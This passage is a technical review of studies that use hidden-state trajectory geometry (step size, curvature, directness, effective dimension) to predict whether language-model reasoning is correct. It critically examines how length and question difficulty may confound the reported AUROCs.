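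CoE-R and CoE-C both combine the size and angle features. CoE-R subtracts the angle feature from the size feature. CoE-C treats each step as an arrow in a plane, with the step size as its length and the angle between the states before and after it as its direction, then averages the arrows and takes the length of the result. If all the arrows point the same way, this length is the average step size, whatever the angle is. CoE-C therefore responds mainly to step size, and to the angles only when they vary between layers. It uses the raw step sizes, without dividing them by the distance between the input and the last layer.

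Wang and colleagues tested both scores on seven instruction-tuned models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Neither needs training. The average AUROCs were:

| Domain | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best of ten other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The angle is less reliable than step size in mathematics. For Qwen1.5-7B, step size alone reached an AUROC of 0.75 in that domain, but CoE-R, which combines step size with the angle, reached only 0.38, so the angle must have reversed the ranking. For Llama3-8B, the angle alone did better than step size in every domain except mathematics.

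The scores also did worse when other researchers tested them. Jiang and colleagues used Chain-of-Embedding as a baseline. Its AUROC averaged about 0.61 over their 24 combinations, and it was 0.38 for Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA.

### How averaging brings length back

The length of a response affects its layer path even when the number of layers is fixed, because each point on the path is an average over tokens. Suppose that between two layers, all token states shift by 3 units in a common direction, and each also moves 12 units in an independent random direction. Over T tokens, the random parts average out to about 12/√T. The averaged path therefore moves √(9 + 9), or 4.2 units, for a response of 16 tokens, but only 3.1 units for one of 400, even though the model processes each token in the same way in both cases.

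CoE-C rises with step size, so in this example it would favour the shorter response. Shorter responses are more often correct, so the score could predict correctness through length alone. Long responses may also contain a different mix of tokens, such as more repetition, which would shift the averages.

Wang and colleagues' main comparison includes ten other methods, but none of them uses response length itself as the score. Some do correct for length, for instance by averaging uncertainty over tokens. The AUROCs also come from one response per question, so they don't measure how well a method separates correct from incorrect responses to the same question.

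*The Geometry of Reasoning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds a correction for difficulty. Its score, GeoR, combines the steps between layers (first-order change) with the differences between successive steps (second-order change). Second-order change can come from a turn or a change in step size, so it doesn't measure bending alone. GeoR then normalises the result by a cross-entropy-based measure of the model's uncertainty about the question. According to the abstract, GeoR outperforms existing methods across eight reasoning models and seven benchmarks.

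This kind of correction can defeat its purpose by adding information about question difficulty to the score. Suppose two questions produce identical paths, but the model is twice as uncertain about one of them. Dividing by uncertainty halves that question's score. If the model also fails that question more often, the pooled AUROC goes up. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question would show whether the geometry itself helps predict correctness. The abstract mentions neither this comparison nor a length baseline.

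### Scalar summaries against full displacement vectors

*Truth as a Trajectory* tests the usual geometric measures on a different task, identifying the correct answer among several supplied ones. The model reads the question together with one of the answers and writes no reasoning. The path lists the displacement at every layer for one token, then does the same for the next token, so the number of points here depends on the length of the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a question and answer of 50 tokens gives 1,600 displacements.

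The measures included step size, the change in step size, total path length and two kinds of curvature. "Directional curvature" is the cosine of the turning angle, and "kinematic curvature" is the size of the change between steps divided by the squared step size. Damirchi and colleagues used the correct answers to search for rules that worked, which made the test generous to these measures. Step size did best, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The results were even less consistent for Qwen2.5-14B. Limiting the path to the answer tokens or to the last token, or averaging over tokens, made the results worse.

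They then trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, on the full displacement vectors. Here is its average accuracy on eight other datasets after training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, alongside four alternatives:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|
| All displacements, in order | 79.3% |
| All displacements, order ignored | 73.2% |
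| Displacements of the last token only | 73.7% |
| Hidden states instead of displacements, in order | 83.6% |
| One middle-layer state, linear classifier | 70.5% |

The direction and order of the displacements both seem to carry information that is lost when a path is reduced to a single number. The useful information may not be about the path's bending or speed, because a displacement is a vector with thousands of entries and can encode what the text is about.

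Hidden states did better than displacements after training on ARC-Challenge and slightly better after training on ARC-Easy, but 7 points worse after training on OpenBookQA, another science dataset. Damirchi and colleagues argue that taking displacements removes information about specific words. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), which also judges supplied answers, measures how much of an answer's wording a regression can recover from the features a detector uses.

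These accuracies come from choosing between answers to the same question, so question difficulty can't explain them. Answer length still could, since test writers often make the correct option longer, and the paper has no baseline that picks by length. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the network was right 96.9% of the time after training on ARC-Challenge but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. A general signature of truth might transfer well between datasets, but it's hard to see why training on another dataset would work better than training on BoolQ.

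The paper leaves model-written reasoning to future work. Its most relevant result for reasoning traces is therefore that simple measures of speed and curvature were unreliable, even when the researchers could choose the rule after seeing the answers.

### Reversals between conversation turns

Liang and colleagues measure how a path bends over a conversation, using one state per user message from a fixed middle layer. They define curvature as the cosine of the turning angle between consecutive steps, so higher values mean a straighter path. A value of 1 means straight on, 0 a right angle and −1 a full reversal.

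Most groups of episodes had a negative median, which means their paths tended to turn by more than 90 degrees. The exception was correct coding episodes, with a median of +0.127. In all six pairings of task and model, failed episodes had a lower mean than correct ones:

| Task | Correct minus failed |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.047 |
| Code | 0.148 |
| Retail, Qwen3-14B | 0.030 |
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 0.035 |
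| Airline, Qwen3-14B | 0.049 |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 0.088 |

The differences are consistent in direction but small. Near a right angle, a gap of 0.030 corresponds to less than two degrees, and the gap for code is about eight degrees. Without AUROCs, it's hard to tell how well these values separate individual episodes.

Liang and colleagues take exactly one state per turn and compare the values at matching turn numbers, which they say removes the confound with length. It does so for their turn-by-turn curves for mathematics, except that later turns include only episodes that are still running. However, the gaps above are differences between whole-episode averages, which can still depend on length. Suppose curvature starts at 0 on turn 2 and falls by 0.02 per turn in every episode. With turns counted from 0, a 10-turn conversation then averages −0.07 and a 20-turn conversation averages −0.17.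 This gap of 0.10 is larger than five of the six observed gaps. Liang and colleagues don't test the number of turns as a predictor, and they don't compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, although they ran five trials of each airline and retail task.

The agent's actions also affect the geometry. Runs of three replies without tool use made up 23.6% of three-action sequences in failed airline episodes but 9.1% in correct ones, and this sequence showed some of the clearest geometric differences. An operator could count such replies without looking at hidden states.

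Liang and colleagues also used curvature to control the agent. It reasoned at length on the first two turns, and after that only when curvature fell below a threshold. Averaged over both domains and both Qwen3 models, the results were:

| When the agent reasons at length | Task success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% | 104,800 |
| Always | 35.3% | 104,100 |
| First two turns only | 34.9% | 99,500 |
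| First two turns, then when curvature is low | 39.4% | 91,900 |
| First two turns, then when variance slope is high | 38.1% | 94,800 |

The paper's headline figure of 39.6% uses the better of the two geometric signals in each setting. About 70% of curvature's gain over never reasoning comes from the first two turns, before curvature is defined. The remaining 4.5 points are still useful, especially as token use fell and fewer episodes reached the 50-turn limit.

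It's less clear that the geometric scores identified the right moments for extra reasoning. The variance slope measures how quickly the states spread out as the conversation continues, and correct episodes had higher slopes. The variance-slope trigger also fires when the slope is high, so if the paper states the rule correctly, it makes the agent reason on turns that resemble those in correct episodes. This trigger worked almost as well as the curvature trigger. Some extra reasoning after the second turn may help whenever it comes, which could be tested with a trigger that fires at random equally often. The curvature thresholds also varied from −0.10 to −0.20 across the four settings, and choosing each one by its results on the same tasks would make the method look better than it is.

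### Comparing the definitions and signs

For two consecutive steps of size 1, the measures called curvature give these values:

| Measure | Straight on | 90° turn | 120° turn | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning angle (Hosseini and Fedorenko) | 0° | 90° | 120° | 180° |
| Menger curvature (Gjølbye and colleagues) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.73 | undefined |
| K (Jiang and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |
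| 1 − cosine (Jiang and colleagues, theory appendix) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Cosine (Liang and colleagues; *Truth as a Trajectory*) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Kinematic curvature (*Truth as a Trajectory*) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2 |

Doubling the size of the steps halves Menger curvature, K and kinematic curvature, and leaves the other three scores unchanged. Kinematic curvature also rises when a path speeds up or slows down without turning.

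Jiang and colleagues find lower curvature in correct traces and Liang and colleagues find higher curvature in correct episodes, yet both conclude that correct reasoning follows a straighter path. Only Liang and colleagues' result supports this directly, because their curvature score is a cosine, which doesn't depend on step size and always falls as the turn gets sharper. Vilas and colleagues found higher aligned change in correct traces, which also suggests a straighter path across 500-token segments, but aligned change falls with trace length too.

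The relationship between turning angle and correctness differs between layers and tokens. In Wang and colleagues' study, correct responses took a more roundabout route through the layers, with smaller angles between the states of neighbouring layers. Furuya and Tanimura found that correct traces had larger angles between the states of neighbouring tokens. Both results can hold because the first path follows an averaged response through the model, while the second follows the text at a given layer. Together they rule out a general claim that correct reasoning is straighter, unless the claim specifies the path and the formula.

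## Classifiers trained on path features

Scores such as net change and curvature each test one idea about what successful reasoning looks like. A classifier combines many measurements of a path and learns from labelled traces how much weight to give each. This usually improves prediction but makes the result harder to interpret, because the classifier will use any information in the measurements that correlates with correct answers, including information about the kind of question.

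### Prediction from the first 64 tokens

Masoomi and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 86 questions from MATH500. Half of the questions came from level 1, the easiest of the benchmark's five levels, and half from level 5, the hardest. Each model wrote three responses per question, of up to 1,200 tokens. A logistic regression learned from 80% of the questions which responses were correct, and the authors tested it on the other 20%, with ten random splits. All three responses to a question always fell on the same side of the split. The average AUROCs were:

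| Model | First 64 tokens | First 20% of tokens | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The beginning of a response predicts correctness almost as well as the whole response, so the authors suggest using the classifier to stop unpromising attempts early. Like StALT's first-quarter score, the 20% version depends on the final length, so an operator couldn't use it while the response is being generated. The 64-token version avoids this problem. Every response had at least 64 tokens, so all the windows are the same length, and response length can't explain most of the early signal.

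Each test set has only about 17 questions, so small differences between these figures mean little. For the smallest model and the first 20% of tokens, the same features scored 0.88 in the main analysis, 0.82 with a different way of splitting the questions, and 0.84 on a separate set of responses.

The first version of the paper, from July 2026, used only the smallest model and 26 questions. It also tested a recurrent network that reads the states in order. This network's AUROC was 0.64 after 20% of the tokens and 0.58 after all of them, well below the logistic regression's 0.81 and 0.84. The order of the states may therefore add little to the prediction, although 26 questions are very few for training such a network.

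### What the 77 inputs measure

Before calculating any features, Masoomi and colleagues project every state onto the 15 directions in which the training states vary most. They then give the classifier these numbers for each response:

| Feature | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| Average position | 15 |
| Spread around the average, by direction | 15 |
| First state | 15 |
| Last observed state | 15 |
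| Average velocity | 15 |
| Average speed | 1 |
| Standard deviation of speed | 1 |

Of the 77 inputs, 45 are plain positions, and none measures turning. The spread doesn't depend on the order of the states. The steps add up to the difference between the last and first states, so the average velocity is that difference divided by the number of steps, as the authors point out. Shuffling the states between the first and the last would change only the two speed measures.

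Positions can reveal a lot about the question. The model computes the first state from the prompt and at most one token it has generated, so this state will be nearly the same for all three responses to a question. The average position over 64 tokens probably reflects whether the model is restating an algebra or a counting problem.

Training the classifier once on the positions and once on the speed measures would show how much the path contributes. The appendix includes neither this test nor an AUROC for token count. The results therefore show that hidden states predict correctness early, but they give little evidence that the shape of the path helps.

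### Comparison with untrained scores

Masoomi and colleagues compare their classifier with two methods that don't learn from labelled responses. One is Chain-of-Embedding, which scores the path of an averaged response through the layers. The other is LLM-Check, a hallucination detector with separate scores for hidden states, attention and token probabilities. These are the AUROCs for some of the scores:

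| Method | 0.5B, first 20% | 0.5B, full | 7B, first 20% | 7B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path features | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| LLM-Check, hidden states | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| LLM-Check, entropy in a window | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| CoE-C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| CoE-R | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The Chain-of-Embedding figures for the small model come from the separate set of responses, on which the path features scored 0.84 and 0.87.

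The classifier leads LLM-Check's hidden-state score by only 0.01 after 20% of the tokens, when early stopping would need the advantage. On full responses from the 7B model, the lead is 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.17. Some lead is expected because the classifier learned from labelled answers to similar questions. Comparing the classifier with a logistic regression trained on the same labels, using only one hidden state or the average state, would have tested the path features much better.

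### How well the difficulty label predicts correctness

Choosing only the easiest and hardest questions makes correctness easy to predict from difficulty. Suppose a score is 1 for every response to a level-1 question and 0 for every response to a level-5 question. Let a be the share of correct responses that answer easy questions, and b the share of failed responses that do. A correct response outscores a failed one with probability a(1 − b), and the two tie with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Counting ties as half gives

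AUROC = ½(1 + a − b)

For example, a model that solves 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones has a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, so the label alone has an AUROC of 0.8.

Applying the formula to the accuracy table in the paper by Masoomi and colleagues gives about 0.78 for the 0.5B model, 0.84 for the 1.5B model and 0.80 for the 7B model. The paper doesn't report these figures itself. For the 1.5B model, the classifier scores lower than the label after 64 tokens (0.80) and after 20% of the tokens (0.77), and only slightly higher after the full response (0.85). For the other two models, the full-response classifier scores 0.10 higher than the label.

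That remaining 0.10 may also come from difficulty, because the label has only two values and Level-5 questions are not all equally hard. A classifier that could tell a fairly hard question from a nearly impossible one would outperform the label without detecting anything about the attempt.

Putting different questions in the training and test sets stops the classifier from memorising which questions the model fails, but the classifier can still learn what hard questions look like and recognise new ones. Reporting the AUROC separately for each level, or comparing only responses to the same question, would have been informative. In a test set of 17 questions, at most about 6% of the pairs of correct and incorrect responses share a question, and probably far fewer, since a model tends to solve an easy question on all three attempts.

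The first version of the paper reports AUROCs of about 0.90 after 20% of the tokens for what it calls "within-question prediction". But this experiment split each question's responses between the training and test sets and then pooled all the questions, so the classifier could score well by learning which questions the model usually gets wrong. That knowledge would be useless in a true within-question comparison.

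Bulut ran a similar test with a baseline for difficulty, using two other small models on MATH problems. The baseline used the difficulty level, the topic, simple statistics of the question's text and the identity of the model, and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on held-out problems. Adding fifteen measures of the first 512 tokens, including entropy and the geometry of the hidden states, raised the AUROC to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.05 to +0.17, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

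### Effective dimension and question difficulty

Masoomi and colleagues also examine difficulty using the effective dimension of a path, which is the smallest number of directions needed to account for a chosen share of its variance, usually 95%. If the variances along a path's four main directions are 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2, the first two directions account for 90% of the total, the first three for 98%, and all four for 100%. The effective dimension is therefore 2 at a threshold of 90%, 3 at 95% and 4 at 99%.

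A classifier that used only these three thresholds separated level-1 from level-5 questions with AUROCs of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96, in order of increasing model size. Layers at half depth and near the output gave almost the same results. The traces therefore contain plenty of information about difficulty that a correctness classifier could use.

It is less clear whether harder questions lead to more complex paths, because longer traces can have more dimensions. In the first version of the paper, the effective dimension was on average about 122 for easy questions and 170 for hard ones. But a trace of n tokens has n states, which span at most n − 1 directions after their average is subtracted, so a 150-token response can't reach 170, however complex its reasoning.

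Below this limit, the effect of length depends on the kind of path. In a random walk with many more dimensions than steps, the direction with the k-th largest variance accounts for about 6/(π²k²) of the total, so about 12 directions account for 95%, whether the walk has 300 steps or 3,000. If the states instead scatter independently over far more directions than there are tokens, the effective dimension is close to 95% of the token count, or about 190 for 200 tokens and 380 for 400. Values of 122 and 170 are far above the random-walk figure, so much of the variance must come from token-to-token scatter, which adds dimensions as the number of tokens grows.

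Masoomi and colleagues checked for one effect of length. Between 11% and 16% of responses to hard questions reached the 1,200-token limit, compared with 0% to 2% of responses to easy ones. After they removed these responses, hard questions still had higher effective dimensions, by 53, 76 and 119 for the three models. But the remaining responses to hard questions may still be longer than those to easy ones. A simple check would be to calculate effective dimension from the same number of tokens in every response.

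They also prove that effective dimension is highest when a path's variance is spread evenly over all directions. This holds for any set of points, and they acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why difficulty would make a model spread its states more evenly.

### Late divergence between correct and failed solutions

Sun and colleagues found that correctness becomes much easier to predict towards the end of a solution. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, with one state before each step label and one before the final answer's marker. The average distances between these states in the last layer were:

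| Move | Correct solutions | Failed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

Steps near the end were smaller in failed solutions, by 5% and then by 12%. The same pattern appeared among solutions with exactly four steps, and the paper reports that it holds for other step counts, so the difference isn't simply a result of failed solutions having more steps.

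They then trained logistic regressions on states from different parts of the solution. The change from step 1 to step 2 predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.63 across layers. Combining the state before the answer marker with the last change between steps raised the average to 0.83, with a peak of 0.87 in layer 29. The best layer averaged 0.852 over three random seeds.

Length explains only part of the path features' predictive performance. The number of steps had an AUROC of 0.649, while the path features still reached 0.847 after the authors balanced correct and failed solutions by length. They don't report a token-count baseline, but their control for length is still one of the more careful ones among the prediction studies.

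The AUROC does not control for question difficulty. The model always picked the most probable token, so it wrote only one solution per question, and every pair in the AUROC compares two different questions. The increase from 0.63 to 0.83 still suggests that the late states contain something the early ones lack, since a classifier that only recognised hard questions should be able to do so from the start. The late states may reflect how the attempt went, or the model may represent a question's difficulty more clearly after working on it.

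The late signal also can't save much computing, because the classifier needs the state before the answer marker. By then the model has written all its steps, and the last one will often contain the answer.

The classifier trained on GSM8K transferred poorly, with an AUROC of 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Sun and colleagues attribute this to different kinds of errors in different tasks. However, the AUROC was lowest, at 0.60, on GSM8K itself when the prompt no longer included an instruction to number the steps. The task was the same, so much of what the classifier learned must have depended on the format of the solution.

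### Locating the first wrong step

A single prediction for the whole trace doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) represent each step by one averaged state and try to find the first wrong step from the resulting path. They expect correct steps to follow one another smoothly and the first error to appear as a sudden departure.

They measure the departure as a transport cost, based on how far a point must move to reach the correct transitions. This equals the point's squared distance from the average correct transition, plus a constant. Each transition consists of the current position, the step that led to it and the change from the previous step.

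The method uses two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher normalizes every state in a trace by subtracting the average of the trace's correct steps and dividing by their spread. It then projects the result onto 16 directions chosen to separate first errors from correct steps, and passes features such as speed and change of direction to a small neural network. Because it needs correctness labels even for the traces it is tested on, it can't be used in practice. The student is a recurrent network that reads the raw states of the whole trace in both directions. It learns from the step labels and the teacher's output, and needs no labels after training.

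The authors tested both on two sets of mathematical solutions (ProcessBench and PRM800K), on generated hallucinations (HaluEval) and on factual questions (TruthfulQA). The AUROCs for identifying wrong steps were:

| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Linear probe | Student without this dataset in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.910 | 0.750 | 0.678 | 0.625 |
| PRM800K | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.913 | 0.513 |
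| HaluEval | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.786 | 0.583 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.900 | 0.514 |

Alvarez and Baheri treat the teacher's results as evidence that hidden states contain a geometric sign of the first error, but the teacher could separate correct steps from wrong ones without such a sign. Suppose a trace has four correct steps, and the states of all its steps, right or wrong, are random draws from the same distribution. Because the average of the four correct states includes those states, their mean squared distance from it is 3/4 of the variance, while that of the wrong states is 5/4. In thousands of dimensions, this gap would separate wrong steps from correct ones almost perfectly. The projection to 16 directions would weaken the effect without removing it.

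The same leak could explain why the teacher keeps an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92 when trained on one language model and tested on another, since it still receives the labels of the test traces. The student's AUROC falls from about 0.94 to between 0.33 and 0.59 in the same test. This drop is expected because different models represent the same text in different coordinates.

The student's results on new traces from familiar datasets don't have this problem, and the student beats the linear probe on all four datasets. However, it has another advantage. Every step after the first error also counts as wrong, so in a trace with an error, the step number alone ranks every wrong step above every correct one. The student reads the whole sequence and can learn how far along a step is, while the linear probe sees one step at a time and has less information about its position. The paper has no baseline that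 uses only the step number.

The student is also not always the best at finding the exact step where an error first occurs. On ProcessBench, it located the first error in 34% of traces, while a simple threshold on token entropy located it in 46%.

### Path features against a probe on one state

If path features detect how a model's reasoning develops, they should beat a probe, a simple classifier trained on a single hidden state. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 programming tasks for a linear probe on the last state of the prompt. At that point the model hasn't written anything, so there is no path to measure. Predicting from prompt length gave 0.657. The tasks and the model differ from those of Masoomi and colleagues, but the result shows that a classifier can reach an AUROC of 0.88 without any information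 about the attempt.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reports an average AUROC of 0.84 for a probe after four reasoning tokens. The probe got slightly worse on longer prefixes. David attributes this decline to easy questions finishing early, so that the later averages increasingly come from hard ones. Within the easy and hard groups, the probe's accuracy stayed almost constant. If the probe had been measuring the progress of the attempt, its accuracy would probably have improved as the model wrote more.

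Studies that compare path features with a single state on the same traces find that path features add little or nothing. In Sun and colleagues' appendix, the single state before the answer marker has an AUROC of 0.859 and the late-step features have 0.853, averaged over three seeds, with both reduced to 128 dimensions. These results don't support their claim that their strongest predictors are changes between steps rather than raw activations.

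Jiang and colleagues' combined progress and curvature score beat a linear probe on the last token, but the margin was small and may depend on a weak baseline. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of reading hidden states to predict whether a response would be harmful. Probes on the last token averaged an AUROC of 0.72 over 28 combinations of model and training data. Probes on the average over all tokens reached 0.91, and probes that took the maximum of each feature reached 0.93. The last-token probe's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Predicting correctness may be different, but a probe on the average state, which ignores token order, is an obvious baseline for any path measure.

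Chrabąszcz and colleagues also track a probe's score as the model writes and train a second classifier on features of the resulting curve, such as its trend, peaks and volatility. The curve is a path of scores rather than hidden states, but it tests whether changes over time add information to a single score. The second classifier helped most where the original probe was weak. On a safety dataset that the probe hadn't trained on, using the curve raised the AUROC from 0.31 to 0.80 for one Gemma model but lowered it slightly, from 0.88 to 0.86, for Qwen3-4B. Reversing the sign of the original score would by itself have raised the Gemma model's AUROC to 0.69, more than three quarters of the gain.

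Path shape also barely differed between correct and incorrect reasoning in COCONUT, a method in which a model reasons by feeding its hidden states back into itself instead of writing text. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) found that the total turning angle of these paths averaged 9.32 for correct reasoning and 9.38 for incorrect reasoning, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The paper's other measures of the paths showed no substantial differences either.

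A plain probe can distinguish correct from failed attempts at the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on a model that passes its states through the same layers several times. Using 48 tokens from before either answer had stated its result, the probe had an AUROC of 0.74 on 73 held-out pairs. Difficulty can't explain this, since both answers in a pair address the same question. The text can, since a classifier that only counted the words in the same tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of those pairs. Over all 237 pairs, this classifier was right in 76% and the probe in 71%. The probe's success also came almost entirely from pairs in which the failed answer committed to a result first. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs and 52% of the rest.

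## Statistical correction for length and difficulty

Most of the prediction studies check trace length only briefly or not at all, but Gjølbye and colleagues built their analysis around it. They estimate how much of each path measure trace length predicts and subtract that part. The rest still varies with the difficulty of the problem, and for directness the relationship changes sign. The study examines difficulty rather than success, so it tests predictors of correct answers only indirectly. But the same correction, with the same weaknesses, can be applied to any measure that changes with length.

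The problems were 500 competitive-programming tasks from Codeforces, 500 mathematics problems from MATH, and 500 puzzles from SATBench, which ask whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The six reasoning models were QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning, and four distilled versions of R1. Each had an instruction-tuned model from the same family as its baseline, but two shared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so there were five baselines. Every model attempted every problem five times.

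### Estimating difficulty with a Rasch model

Codeforces gives its problems numerical ratings, MATH sorts them into five levels, and the usual yardstick for a satisfiability puzzle is its number of clauses. To get a continuous scale in each domain, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives test-taker j an ability θⱼ and problem i a difficulty bᵢ, and assumes

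probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(bᵢ − θⱼ))

For example, QwQ-32B has an estimated ability of +0.82 on code and its baseline has −1.89. On a problem of difficulty 0.82, the formula gives QwQ-32B a 50% chance of success and the baseline 6%. On a problem one unit easier, their chances rise to 73% and 15%.

The difficulty estimates come from 32 language models, 21 of which contributed only records of whether their answers were right. If each model attempts every problem the same number of times, ranking the problems by estimated difficulty is the same as ranking them by total failures. The later analysis uses only this ranking, so a "harder" problem is one that these 32 models solved less often.

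Leaving out any one model barely changed the ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.99. The ranking agrees only moderately with the outside labels (0.55 with Codeforces ratings, 0.42 with MATH levels and 0.56 with clause counts).

The mathematics scale looks doubtful. Four of the six reasoning models have lower estimated ability on it than their baselines, and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+1.02) ranks below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (+1.59). Marking problems seem a more likely cause than differences in skill, for instance if the checker missed answers in unusual formats or the token limit cut long attempts short. Such errors would add noise to the difficulty ranking and weaken any correlation with it. On satisfiability, a model that guesses is right about half the time, but the Rasch formula lets the chance of success fall toward zero. This mismatch makes it harder to tell the most difficult puzzles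 apart.

### Subtracting what length predicts

For each model and layer, Gjølbye and colleagues average directness over the five attempts at a problem and average the trace length N in the same way. They then fit

average directness = β₀ + β₁ log N + residual

by least squares across the problems. The residual is the length-corrected directness. It is positive if the model's path on that problem is more direct than the model's paths of that length usually are. The last step is the rank correlation between the residuals and difficulty, for which the main results use the median over five layers.

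Suppose the fitted line predicts a directness of 0.10 at 1,000 tokens and 0.04 at 10,000. An easy problem takes 1,000 tokens and has a directness of 0.09, so its residual is −0.01. A hard problem takes 10,000 tokens and has a directness of 0.05, so its residual is +0.01. The hard problem's path is less direct than the easy problem's before correction but more direct after it.

On code, the correction moved the reasoning models' median correlation between directness and difficulty from −0.73 to +0.41, and the corrected correlation was positive for all six models. The corrected median for their baselines was −0.04. In mathematics, the corrected medians were +0.05 for reasoning models and −0.11 for baselines. In satisfiability, they were +0.26 and +0.24, so the positive relationship there has little to do with reasoning training.

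If we treat these rank correlations as ordinary linear ones, the raw value of −0.73 and the corrected value of +0.41 for code are compatible only if directness and log length correlate at about −0.95 or more strongly. Length would then account for roughly nine tenths of the variation in directness between problems, and the +0.41 would describe the remaining tenth. A small error in the fitted curve could therefore change the corrected value a lot.

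On code, the reasoning models and baselines are also less comparable than the matched pairs suggest. A baseline's path stops at its first block of code, which for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct typically comes 38% of the way through the output. The reasoning part of QwQ-32B's output typically takes up 97% of the total. So the baseline's path mostly covers a plan, while the reasoning model's path also covers drafts, tests and revisions.

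### Other measures after correction

After correction, curvature variability (how unevenly a path bends) had a correlation of −0.52 with difficulty for reasoning models on code and about zero for their baselines. The effects were small in mathematics, and the median correlation in satisfiability was −0.07 for both groups.

PCA90 is the effective dimension of a path at a threshold of 90%. After correction for length, its correlation with difficulty on code fell from +0.65 to +0.18 for reasoning models and from +0.24 to −0.03 for baselines. On satisfiability problems, the reasoning models' correlation fell from +0.58 to zero. Length could therefore also explain much of the higher effective dimension that Masoomi and colleagues found on harder questions.

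Gjølbye and colleagues also had three small language models label the sentences of the code traces by function. In the R1-distilled model with 7 billion parameters, changes of strategy accounted statistically for 82% of the link between difficulty and corrected directness, and expressions of doubt for 98%. These shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%. Models probably do both more often on harder problems. If so, more direct paths tend to contain more changes of strategy and more doubt, which doesn't fit the picture of a direct path as uninterrupted progress. The result held in all four R1-distilled models but not clearly in QwQ-32B. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the strongest link was with verification.

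### How the result depends on the fitted curve

A straight line in log N is only one possible correction, and it doesn't fit even a random walk, whose directness falls as N^(−1/2). Take five random walks, on problems ordered from easiest to hardest:

| Steps | Directness | Line in log N | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0316 | 0.0306 | +0.0010 |
| 8,000 | 0.0112 | 0.0135 | −0.0023 |
| 12,000 | 0.0091 | 0.0101 | −0.0010 |
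| 16,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0077 | +0.0002 |
| 24,000 | 0.0065 | 0.0044 | +0.0021 |

The correction changes the rank correlation between directness and difficulty from −1 to +0.4, even though the walks differ only in length. The sign reverses because four of the five lengths lie close together at the long end, where the curve flattens but the line keeps falling. If each walk were twice as long as the one before, the corrected value would be −0.1.

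Plotting the residuals against length would reveal the problem, because here they rise with both length and difficulty. Gjølbye and colleagues made such plots for code and found little remaining association between corrected directness and length. They also repeated the analysis with N^(−1/2) in place of log N, which exactly removes the pattern of a pure random walk. The results closely matched the main ones (rank agreement of +0.96). The artefact in the table is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

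For directness, two further corrections disagree with the main one. The first fits log directness against log N, which removes any relationship in which directness falls as a fixed power of length. It would exactly correct both a random walk and a path of points scattered around a centre, whose directness falls as 1/N. The second compares only problems with similar trace lengths, so it needs no fitted curve. Their rank agreement with the main correction was −0.003 and −0.62, respectively.

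Gjølbye and colleagues write that the gap between reasoning models and baselines on code remains under all four corrections, though its size varies. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement figures if they cover all eleven models. If every reasoning model ranked above every baseline under two corrections, the agreement between those corrections would be at least +0.5, even if the order within each group were completely reversed. Perhaps the figures cover only the reasoning models, in which case the gap could remain while their order changes. Either way, each model's value depends heavily on the choice of curve.

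Curvature variability looks more stable, with agreements of +0.96, +0.95 and +0.50, but the size of its effect depends on the correction. The median effect for reasoning models on code was about −0.50 with log N, −0.46 with N^(−1/2) and −0.25 with the log-log fit. It was only about −0.02 with groups of similar length, the correction that assumes least about the curve.

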